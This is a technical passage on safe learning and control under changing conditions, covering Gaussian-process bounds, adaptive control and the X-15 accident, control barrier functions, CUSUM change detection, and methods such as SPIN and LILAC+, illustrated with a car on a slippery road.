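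A less obvious weakness of the standard Gaussian-process formula is that, once the kernel and noise level are fixed, $\sigma_n$ depends on which inputs the agent tried but not on what it measured. For a single constant quantity, such as friction, the process effectively averages the readings. Suppose the car has 100 readings of 0.8, each with a typical error of 0.1, and then five readings of 0.3. The average is 0.776, and two standard deviations of that estimate are only 0.02. The car would treat 24.4 m/s as safe, even though its last five readings came from a slippery road.

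A network ensemble can adjust to contradictory data when it is retrained, but retraining takes time. In Dyna-SAuR, training one filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for the walking robot.

In one experiment, As and colleagues did change the dynamics. A simulated robot trained for 300,000 steps, then continued with a different motor gear and different floor damping. ActSafe did not always stay safe after the change if it lacked its pessimism about the model or its cautious optimiser. The pessimism probably helped by leaving a margin that could absorb a moderate change. However, the experiment covered only one kind of shift, and the dynamics did not change again.

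### A bound that expires

With a known limit on the rate of change, as in a non-stationary MDP, the agent can widen its bounds as its measurements age. Suppose a braking test has shown that $\mu$ is at least 0.5, and friction can fall by at most 0.01 per second. After $t$ seconds without another test, the car can rely on $0.5-0.01t$:

| Time since the test | Friction still assured | Highest safe speed |
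|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.5 | 19.8 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.4 | 17.7 m/s |
| 20 s | 0.3 | 15.3 m/s |
| 30 s | 0.2 | 12.5 m/s |
| 40 s | 0.1 | 8.9 m/s |

The safe set shrinks even though nothing has gone wrong and the road may not have changed. The car has to slow down or test again. Slowing from 19.8 to 15.3 m/s over 20 seconds requires only very gentle braking, so the car can stay below the limit as it falls.

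Slowing down also makes the next test safe. At 15.3 m/s, the car can try to brake at 0.5 g, because it will stop within 40 m even if friction has fallen to 0.3. If the tyres supply the full 0.5 g, it can return to 19.8 m/s. Ignoring the time lost in the tests, a car that tests every 20 seconds could average about 17.7 m/s, and one that tests every five seconds about 19.3 m/s. But the more frequent tests mean braking hard twelve times a minute, and most passengers would probably prefer the slower journey.

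As with any such limit, the calculation fails on a sudden patch of ice, even just after a successful test.

### How much history to keep

Real friction readings are noisy, so the car has to combine several of them. The simplest way is a *sliding window*, which keeps the latest $n$ readings and discards the rest. A longer window averages out more noise but includes older readings. Suppose the car takes one reading per second, with a typical random error of 0.1, and friction can again fall by 0.01 per second. If the car allows two standard errors for noise, it must subtract

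$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt n}+0.01\times\frac{n-1}{2}$$

from the average. The second term is the most that friction could have fallen, on average, since the readings in the window.

| Readings in the window | Allowance for noise | Allowance for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.076 | 0.030 | 0.106 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.515 |

The best window contains seven readings. If their average is 0.5, the car subtracts a total allowance of about 0.11, so it can count on friction of about 0.39 and drive at 17.6 m/s. With 100 readings and the same average, it can't be sure of any friction. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would contain 34 readings and the total allowance would be about 0.05. For a given rate of drift, even unlimited data can't reduce the allowance below the best window's value, because readings become outdated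 while the car waits for new ones.

*Discounting* avoids the sharp cut-off by giving older readings less weight. If each reading counts 20% less than the one after it, the total allowance is 0.107, almost the same as with the best window. The designer still has to choose the discount rate, which requires some idea of how fast the environment changes.

### Gaussian processes that forget

A *time-varying Gaussian process* makes this discounting part of the model. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the unknown function changes a little at random at every step:

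$$f_{t+1}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,f_t+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,g_{t+1}$$

Here the average of $f$ is set to zero, $g_{t+1}$ is a fresh random function from the same distribution as $f$, and $\varepsilon$ is the drift rate. The correlation between the present function and the one $t$ steps ago is $(1-\varepsilon)^{t/2}$, so the bounds widen when no new data arrive.

For example, suppose that in the car's model, friction has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 per second. Twenty seconds ago, the car took an exact reading of 0.5. Since then, the model's estimate has moved back towards the average, to 0.51, and the estimate's standard deviation has grown from zero to 0.064. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound on friction is 0.38, which allows a speed of 17.3 m/s.

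The earlier rule allowed only 15.3 m/s after 20 seconds, because it was based on the fastest possible fall in friction. Such a steep fall is unlikely under the time-varying process. However long the car goes without a test, the lower bound on friction never drops below about 0.28. If the road turns to ice with $\mu=0.1$, the car will keep driving at 14.9 m/s or more until new readings arrive. A designer who uses this model has to make sure the prior distribution covers the worst roads.

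*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* applies SafeOpt with a kernel that covers both controller settings and time. Several agents tune their controllers at once, and each models its own reward as a function that changes over time. At every step, an agent recomputes its safe set from a forecast of the next step, so a setting can leave the set. The method still needs an initial experiment known to be safe, and a one-step forecast gives little information about whether a setting would stay safe for an hour.

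### Error bounds that react to misses

Conformal prediction, which Adaptive Shielding uses for its error bounds, needs no kernel and no limit on smoothness. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a version for changing environments. It adjusts the failure rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to calculate the bound:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

The target failure rate is $\alpha$, the step size is $\eta$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next bound. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ no matter how the environment changes.

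With a target of 2% and a step size of 0.005, three misses in a row reduce $\alpha_t$ to 0.53%. With only a hundred recorded errors, the bound at that rate is infinite, so no action passes the safety check. The bound becomes finite again after about 46 steps without a miss.

The guarantee covers only the average over time, so in the first 1,000 steps the share of misses could differ from the target by as much as 20 percentage points. If the car first brakes hard on the slippery road because of an obstacle, the bound would widen too late to help, even if it became infinite.

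## Adaptive control and safety filters

Gaussian processes and neural networks have to learn the form of the dynamics from data. Engineers often know the form and lack only a few numbers, such as a mass or a drag coefficient. *Adaptive control* adjusts a controller to these unknown numbers while the system runs. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) traces the field to the 1950s, long before modern reinforcement learning.

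### The simplest adaptive controller

Suppose a car is $x$ metres to the right of the centre of its lane, on a road that slopes away on both sides. The further out the car is, the steeper the slope and the faster the car drifts. If steering moves the car sideways at speed $u$, a simplified model is

$$x'=ax+u$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$ and $a$ is an unknown constant. A designer who knew $a$ could set $u=-(a+1)x$. This gives $x'=-x$, so the car returns to the centre. The adaptive controller instead uses

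$$u=-kx,\qquad k'=g\,x^2$$

The *gain* $k$ determines how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. It rises while the car is off centre, and $g$ sets how fast.

To prove that this works, control theorists look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never increases while the system runs. Here it is

$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2g}$$

The first term measures how far the car is from the centre, and the second how far the gain is from $a+1$. Differentiating gives

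$$V'=x\,x'+\frac{(k-a-1)\,k'}{g}=(a-k)x^2+(k-a-1)x^2=-x^2$$

So $V$ never increases, and $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. The total of $x^2$ over time cannot exceed the initial value of $V$, so $x$ tends to zero. The controller never has to calculate $V$, which contains the unknown $a$, or find out what $a$ is.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof limits $x$, but the designer does not choose the limit. If $k$ starts at zero and $a$ is positive, the largest deviation is

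$$x_{\max}=\sqrt{x_0^2+\frac{a^2}{g}}$$

where $x_0$ is the initial deviation. The car reaches this point when $k$ has risen to $a$. Suppose it starts 0.2 m off centre and has to stay within 0.9 m. With $a=1$ and $g=1$, it drifts out to 1.02 m before it turns back. With $a=3$, it would reach 3 m, in the next lane.

Faster adaptation reduces the peak. With $g=12$, the car stays within 0.9 m for any $a$ up to 3. But a designer who knows that $a$ is at most 3 could instead fix the gain at 4, and the car would never drift outwards. In this example, anyone who knows enough about $a$ to guarantee the limit doesn't need adaptation for safety.

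### When adaptation causes instability

In the model, a higher gain is always safe, but real steering responds with a delay, so too strong a correction makes the car swing from side to side. If the steering command passes through two stages, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, and $a=1$, a standard stability calculation shows that the swings grow over time once $k$ exceeds 16.2.

A light crosswind is enough to raise the gain to that level. If the wind pushes the car to the right at 0.1 m/s, the car settles slightly off centre, where the steering balances the wind. The deviation never reaches zero, so $k$ keeps rising. With $g=12$, $k$ passes 16.2 after about 2.7 hours. By then the car is only 7 mm off centre, so its lane-keeping appears to improve until it fails.

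*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) found this *parameter drift* in the main algorithms of the time. The paper studied *model-reference adaptive control*, in which the designer specifies a *reference model* of the desired response. The controller adjusts its gains according to the difference between the model's output and the system's actual output.

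In the main simulation, the designer's model of the system was a simple lag of one second, which omitted a faster component of the simulated system. No amount of corrective feedback could make the modeled system unstable, but with the faster component included, the published equations give a stability limit of 17.0 for a fixed feedback gain. The adaptive controller started at a gain of 0.65.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
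|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | becomes unstable |
| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | none | settles |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | becomes unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | gain drifts until the system is unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | gain drifts until the system is unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the system's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives late enough to add to the error. Drift can happen at any frequency. A smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so in the car example, halving the wind would make the failure take four times as long.

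Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods of control. Their journal version (Rohrs et al., 1985) appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the work had caused so much debate.

Researchers responded with modifications such as *projection*, which keeps each adjustable parameter within a preset range. Capping the car's gain at 10, for example, would stop the crosswind from pushing it to 16.2. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. To choose the range, the designer still needs some idea of how large the omitted lags could be.

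### The X-15 accident

By the time of this debate, an adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal accident involving the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew higher than 100 km. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at that altitude but rapidly became more effective during re-entry. The third X-15 therefore had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains.

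NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised each gain until the control loop was close to instability and began to oscillate slightly. The system then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This gave the highest usable gain at every altitude, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. The system proved reliable over 65 flights, and NASA considered the aircraft superior to the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

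The method used the size of the oscillation to measure how close the gain was to its limit. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that this measure could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contain some of the same frequencies as the oscillation, so they made the system lower the gain unnecessarily. A very large signal could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The system then raised the gain past the critical value, and the loop became unstable. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, and once the oscillation reached that rate it sustained itself.

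On 15 November 1967, an experiment in a wingtip pod caused electrical arcing one minute after launch. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes and repeatedly drove the gains too low. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the times of the events that followed:

- At 10:33:05, the pilot, Major Michael Adams, switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system.
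- At 10:34:01, he reported that he was in a spin. According to Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and near Mach 5.
- At 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- At 10:34:37, the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces to their limits at full speed.
- At 10:34:54, the aircraft began to break up. Adams was killed.

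Adaptation was one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the arcing and the break-up to the oscillation, which would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the system. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

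The engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. In a later NASA article (2015), Orr says that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation that prevented recovery. He found it with a mathematical method from the early twentieth century. Designers of learned controllers could miss similar problems, because they often have no equations to analyse and depend on simulation.

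NASA applied the lessons to the controller for its Space Launch System rocket. This controller has fixed gains and an adaptive part that increases the response when the tracking error is excessive and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 trajectories.

### Neural-Fly

A more recent approach combines adaptive control with a neural network. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a drone controller that predicts the force of the wind much as a function encoder would. The fixed basis functions represent what different winds have in common, and only the coefficients change with the wind. An adaptive law updates the coefficients using both the drone's deviation from its path and the error in the predicted force.

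The network learned from only 12 minutes of flight data. In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s (43.6 km/h), the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than the best existing nonlinear and adaptive controllers. The controller has also been proven stable but, as with the simple lane-keeping controller, the proof does not guarantee that the drone will stay within a distance the designer chose in advance, such as the distance to a wall.

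### Control barrier functions

To enforce a limit of that kind, engineers use a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents it as the counterpart for safety of the Lyapunov function, which deals with reaching a target. At every moment, the controller has to choose an action $u$ that satisfies

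$$h'(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. At $h=0$ it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

This condition can serve as a safety filter, which takes the action a policy proposes and finds the closest action that meets the condition. In many mechanical systems, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. Adaptive Shielding, by comparison, can only choose among the actions it has sampled.

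Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $D$ and speed $v$. A natural barrier function is the distance that would remain after full braking, $h=D-v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is again the acceleration due to gravity. If the car brakes at $b$ times $g$, the condition becomes

$$b\ \ge\ \mu\left(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

At 20 m/s on a dry road ($\mu=0.8$), with the obstacle 40 m away, $h$ is 14.5 m. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the car has to brake at 0.51 g or more. The filter leaves unchanged a policy's proposal to brake at 0.6 g, but raises a proposal of 0.3 g to 0.51 g.

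On a slippery road with $\mu=0.3$, the same position and speed give $h=-28$ m, but a filter that still uses $\mu=0.8$ would calculate $h=14.5$ m.

Engineers have begun to use these filters on full-size aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet modified to test flight control systems. A filter on a real jet has to work despite sensor errors and delays that simulations often omit.

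### Barriers for unknown parameters

Taylor and Ames, in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), combine barrier functions with adaptive control. Their idea can be worked out for the car that has to stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre. The margin on the right is $h=0.9-x$. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat a$ of the unknown constant, with error $e=a-\hat a$. The proof uses a reduced margin:

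$$W=h-\frac{e^2}{2g}$$

The controller updates its estimate by $\hat a'=g\,x$, where $g$ is once more the speed of adaptation, and steers so that the *predicted* movement $\hat a x+u$ is never outwards. The effects of the error then cancel:

$$W'=-(\hat a x+u)\ \ge\ 0$$

If $W$ is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative, so the car stays within the limit even while its estimate is wrong. The simple adaptive controller lacked this guarantee. The guarantee requires an initial margin of at least $e^2/(2g)$. For $g=4$, this is 0.125 m if the error is at most 1, and 1.125 m if the error is up to 3. The larger margin exceeds the 0.9 m between the lane centre and the limit, so the car would have to adapt faster.

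The rule is very restrictive, because it prevents the car from moving outwards even from the middle of the lane, for instance to avoid a pothole. Lopez, Slotine and How relax it in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020). In the lane example, their condition is

$$\hat a x+u\ \le\ \alpha\left(h-\frac{e_{\max}^2}{2g}\right)$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the largest error that is still possible. The car can now move outwards until only the buffer $e_{\max}^2/(2g)$ remains. With $e_{\max}=1$, it can go as far as 0.775 m. As data reduce $e_{\max}$, the buffer shrinks.

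The guarantee assumes that $a$ is constant. If $a$ jumps, the car still stays within the limit as long as its margin at that moment is at least the buffer for the new error. Suppose data from a steady road have reduced $e_{\max}$ to 0.2 and the buffer to 5 mm, and the car is driving with a margin of exactly 5 mm. If the error suddenly rises to 1, the car can go 12 cm over the limit before the controller corrects it. The car would have stayed within the limit if it had kept the original buffer.

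### Ruling out parameter values

A controller can reduce $e_{\max}$ by keeping a set of possible values for $a$ and removing those that contradict its measurements. This requires a bound that the measurement error never exceeds. Statistical error bounds instead allow a small probability that the true value lies outside them.

For example, suppose $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the car measures its sideways speed to within 0.1 m/s. At $x=0.5$ m it steers at $u=-0.5$ m/s and measures a speed of −0.2 m/s. The drift $0.5a$ must then be between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, so $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. With $g=4$, this narrower range cuts the buffer from 0.125 m to 0.02 m.

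The same measurement at $x=0.05$ m would rule out nothing, because the drift there is smaller than the measurement error. A controller that keeps the car perfectly centred therefore learns almost nothing about the road. Control theorists call the variation needed for learning *persistent excitation*, and in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (2024), the extra caution disappears when this condition holds. In practice, the car has to move around in its lane before the controller can let it use more of the lane.

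*Adaptive predictive control* uses such a set for planning. At each step the controller plans several seconds ahead and accepts only plans that meet the limits for every parameter value still in the set. It carries out the first action, takes a new measurement, removes the values inconsistent with it and plans again. The controller can therefore slow down well before a bend, whereas a barrier filter uses only the present state and relies on $h$ to account for the future.

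If the road changes, the set may no longer contain the true value. Suppose the set is 0.4 to 0.8 and $a$ becomes 1.5. The next measurement at $x=0.5$ m would put $a$ between 1.3 and 1.7, which doesn't overlap the old set, so the updated set would be empty. An empty set is a clear sign that the environment has changed or that the assumed error bound was wrong. But it appears only after an informative measurement, and until then the controller acts on the old set. A designer who knows how fast $a$ can change can restore the guarantee by widening the set at every step, as with the friction bound that expires.

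### Adding a learned policy

All these methods can work with a policy that comes from reinforcement learning, and the policy itself needs no proof of safety:

| Method | Role of the learned policy | When the safety guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-reference adaptive control | Sets the target that the controller follows | The method guarantees no preset safety limit |
| Control barrier function | Proposes actions, which the filter changes as little as possible | The state is already unsafe, or the actuators are too weak |
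| Adaptive barrier functions | The same, with a model that updates during operation | The margin is smaller than the buffer for parameter error |
| Adaptive predictive control | Proposes an action, which the controller accepts if a safe plan can follow it | No single plan is safe for every remaining parameter value |

An easily overlooked problem is that the actuators may be too weak to keep the system safe. Suppose the car's steering can move it sideways at 0.5 m/s at most. With $a=1$, the car drifts outwards at 0.7 m/s when it is 0.7 m from the centre, so no steering command can stop it from crossing the limit at 0.9 m. Steering can keep the car within the limit only if it starts no more than 0.5 m from the centre. Under Taylor and Ames's definition, $h=0.9-x$ is then not a control barrier function, because a suitable action has to exist throughout the safe set.

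Limits on actuator speed add to the problem, as they did on the X-15. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) builds hard limits on actuator magnitude and rate into an adaptive flight controller and proves stability under them. For a barrier filter, the designer has to find a smaller safe set that accounts for the limits, which is difficult for systems with many joints or control surfaces.

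Two constraints can also conflict. If a lorry is close behind, braking to avoid an obstacle ahead may cause a collision from the rear. Many filters allow constraint violations at a high penalty so that the optimisation always has a solution. The car then does something reasonable, but the safety proof no longer applies. Designers who use such a filter should therefore record how often it allows a violation, because the policy's own actions do not show this.

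## Detecting and forecasting change in time

An adaptive controller can detect that the road has changed if no parameter value still fits its measurements. The mismatch is rarely this clear when measurements are noisy, so an agent usually needs several readings to detect a change. Until then, it acts on its old estimate.

### Cumulative sums

The standard method for gathering this evidence is the *cumulative sum* test (CUSUM), which, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Page introduced in 1954. The test gives each reading $x$ a score

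$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probability densities of the readings before and after the change. The score is positive if the reading fits the new conditions better than the old ones. The test adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n=\max\big(0,\ W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\big)$$

The test raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Because $W_n$ can't go below zero, a long record of dry driving doesn't outweigh new evidence the way it did when the car averaged its last 100 friction readings.

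Suppose the car estimates friction from wheel slip in ordinary driving, ten times a second, with a standard error of 0.5 per reading. If friction falls from 0.8 on a dry road to 0.3 on a slippery one, the average reading falls by one standard deviation. Each reading gets a score of $x-\tfrac12$, where $x$ is the number of standard deviations by which it lies below 0.8. The average score is −0.5 on the dry road and +0.5 on the slippery one.

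A lower threshold brings the alarm forward but also causes more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the standard approximation for the average delay, in readings:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average number of readings between false alarms and $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average score of a reading after the change. For a Gaussian shift of one standard deviation, $D$ is 0.5. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 readings. At 25 m/s, the car covers 46 m in that time, more than the 40 m visible ahead.

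Ten thousand readings take only 17 minutes, so a designer may well want fewer false alarms than that:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 14 readings | 35 m |
| 17 minutes | 18 readings | 46 m |
| 2.8 hours | 23 readings | 58 m |
| 28 hours | 28 readings | 69 m |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than half a second to the delay. The accuracy of the readings matters more, because $D$ grows with the square of the shift in standard deviations. If the typical error were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the delay in the second row would rise to 74 readings, or 184 m. With an error of 0.1, one or two readings would usually be enough.

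*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes $\ln\gamma/D$ as a lower bound on any detector's detection delay, since each reading supplies $D$ units of evidence on average and the alarm requires $\ln\gamma$. Strictly, this holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. The exact figures come from integral equations that usually have to be solved numerically, as *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) explains. A closer approximation shows that a threshold of 9.21 gives the car only one false alarm per 64,000 readings. A threshold of about 7.4 would give one per 10,000 and a delay of 15 readings, or 38 m, which is still almost the whole sight distance.

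### When the readings contain little evidence

CUSUM also requires the designer to specify what the readings will look like after the change. Suppose the designer specifies a fall in friction to 0.3, but friction falls only to 0.55, where the highest safe speed is 20.8 m/s. The average score is then zero, so the total reaches the threshold of 9.21 only through chance fluctuations. This takes about 108 readings on average, during which the car travels 270 m at an unsafe speed.

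If the car estimates friction only from gentle braking, the readings are the same on both roads, so $D$ is zero and no threshold makes the test work. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls this an information-theoretic failure of passive detection, as opposed to a weak statistical test, and proposes deliberate interventions to obtain the missing evidence. *DARLING* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method with built-in change detectors, forces probes at regular intervals for the same reason. If the car makes a hard test stop every 20 seconds, the road will have been slippery for ten seconds on average before the next test. Each probe must also be safe on the new road, so probing brings back the conflict between exploration and safety.

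Some agents monitor their rewards instead. This works poorly for the car because the slippery road doesn't affect its journey times until the car meets an obstacle, which happens on one trip in 50.

*DARLING* monitors the reward and the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Using more detectors can catch more kinds of change but also raises more false alarms. With 1,000 detectors running at once, each can raise only one false alarm per 10 million readings if the total is to stay at one per 10,000. By the standard approximation, this stricter limit increases the detection delay from 18 to 32 readings.

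### Protection before the alarm

The car travels 46 m before the alarm, then needs another 66 m of full braking to slow to 15.3 m/s. It therefore drives too fast for the slippery road for a total of 112 m.

The car also has to find out what the new conditions are. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detection and adaptation as separate steps, and *Trivium* (2026) adds the time needed to identify the new environment to the detection delay. The car can avoid most of the extra risk during identification if it responds to every alarm by slowing to its robust speed of 12.5 m/s and then estimates the friction at that speed.

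Whether the remaining exposure is acceptable depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a trip is 10 km long, the road turns slippery once, and an obstacle appears at a random point on one trip in 50. The probability that an obstacle appears within the 112 m is 0.02 × 112/10,000, or about 0.0002. This is well below the limit of 0.001 collisions per trip, so a detector may be good enough for a soft limit. The calculation assumes that obstacles are no more common where the road becomes slippery, which is doubtful because other cars may have just crashed there.

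If a safety limit must never be broken, a change detector is not enough, because it can't help with an obstacle that appears before the alarm. Protection from that obstacle has to come from a robust speed limit or an early warning.

### Four classes of adaptation

In his survey of January 2026, Tomashevskiy classifies safe learning methods by how they adapt to change:

| Class | How the agent responds to change | Example |
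|---|---|---|
| Passive | Stays among familiar states or in a known safe set | Learning inside a region of attraction |
| Reactive | Updates its policy as new data arrive | Methods that restart learning periodically |
| Quick | Infers the present context and adapts to it | Meta-SRL |
| Proactive | Predicts the next context | FTLPP, which models the sequence of tasks as a Markov process |

These classes overlap, partly because their names refer to different properties. "Passive" describes where the agent operates, "quick" describes how fast it adapts, and "proactive" describes when it starts adapting. According to the survey, quick methods identify a change only after it has happened, which would also make them reactive. A shielding method by Carr and colleagues is listed as reactive in one of the survey's tables and as quick in another.

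The survey also classes the method from *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) as reactive, apparently because it doesn't predict the context, although it does forecast future performance. The survey classes only one method as proactive. Designers may find it more useful to ask what information a method uses (past data, an estimate of the present or a forecast), since one method can use all three.

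Tomashevskiy also proposes adding a limit to the usual limits on cost, $t_{\text{adj}}\le\sigma_{\text{adj}}$, where $t_{\text{adj}}$ is the time the agent needs to return to normal performance. Under a simple criterion in the survey, which Tomashevskiy calls naive, adjustment is complete when the agent's performance changes at the same rate as the best achievable performance. An agent that stayed far below the best performance by a constant amount would pass. The criterion also measures performance instead of harm, so a car that kept its usual journey times on ice could count as fully adjusted.

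### Forecasting a policy's performance

A forecast can make slowing down much easier. If the car brakes fully while it is still on the dry road, it needs 25 m to slow from 25 to 15.3 m/s, compared with 66 m on the slippery road. With 100 m of warning, it can brake gently at 0.2 g.

The method of Chandak and colleagues, called SPIN, forecasts how well a policy will perform in a future episode. It adopts a new policy only if that policy will probably do at least as well as a trusted one:

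$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}},k+\delta)\ge\rho(\pi_{\text{safe}},k+\delta)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\rho$ is the expected reward, $k$ is the latest episode and $\delta$ is the number of episodes ahead. Safety here means being no worse than a trusted baseline.

Suppose a candidate policy would have earned 12 units per episode a year ago and 8 units today, with a steady decline in between, while the trusted policy has always earned 9. An algorithm that averages the whole year gives the candidate 10 units and prefers it. SPIN continues the trend and keeps the trusted policy. It works as follows:

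1. It divides the recorded episodes into training and test data.
2. It estimates what a policy would have earned in each past episode by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to actions that the policy would have taken more often.
3. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future.
4. It randomly flips the signs of the fitting errors and refits the curve many times, which gives a confidence interval for the forecast.
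5. It uses the training data to choose the candidate with the highest lower bound, and the test data to compare this candidate with the trusted policy.

The candidate passes only if its lower bound is above the trusted policy's upper bound. If the intervals were 64 to 75 for the candidate and 60 to 66 for the trusted policy, SPIN would make no change.

The method assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend and that the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes. Chandak and colleagues considered limiting the change in the dynamics instead, but such a limit constrains performance only loosely. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound allows a policy's performance to change by 9.9 units per episode even if the transition probabilities change by only 0.001 in total. Performance can span only 200 units, so after about 20 episodes the bound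 no longer restricts it.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system and a diabetes simulator, with a permitted failure rate of 5%. In the recommender task, users' interests changed at speeds from 0 (no change) to 3:

| Share of safety violations | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
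| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN slightly exceeded the target at the two higher speeds. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the confidence level only as the number of episodes grows without limit. The method that ignored change failed most often when change was slow, because its estimates were then certain enough for it to adopt worse policies. Faster change made the estimates so uncertain that it usually kept the trusted policy.

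### LILAC+

Tomashevskiy followed his survey with two methods, published in May and July 2026. The July paper gives his first name as Timothy instead of Timofey, but all three works come from the same department at McMaster University and are almost certainly by the same person. The two methods use related ideas and were tested on the same simulated merging task, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

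The May method, LILAC+, appears in Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. It describes the context by traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A predictor counts how often one context has followed another and forecasts the most likely sequence, with a preference for no change. LILAC+ then sets three kinds of constraint:

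- *Context-based constraints* set limits such as the minimum gap to the car in front, according to the present and predicted context.
- *Adaptation-speed constraints* tighten these limits if the context is likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.
- *Soft-to-hard constraints* convert the remaining cost budget into a limit for the next step.

The limit for the next step is

$$\tau=\frac{B}{N}\times\frac{1}{1+w_1R+w_2\max(0,\rho-1)}$$

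where $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left and $R$ the predicted risk. The ratio $\rho$ compares the required speed of adaptation with the agent's estimated capacity, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. For example, with a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the agent may normally incur a cost of 0.1 per step. If $R=1$, $\rho=1.5$, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, the limit falls to 0.033. The agent carries out a proposed action only if it meets all three kinds of constraint, and otherwise uses a fallback.

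The main comparison covers 30 runs under strong changes in traffic:

| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had 67% fewer violations than fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. However, fixed constraints alone removed about 97% of the violations. Stricter fixed constraints might have done as well as LILAC+, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

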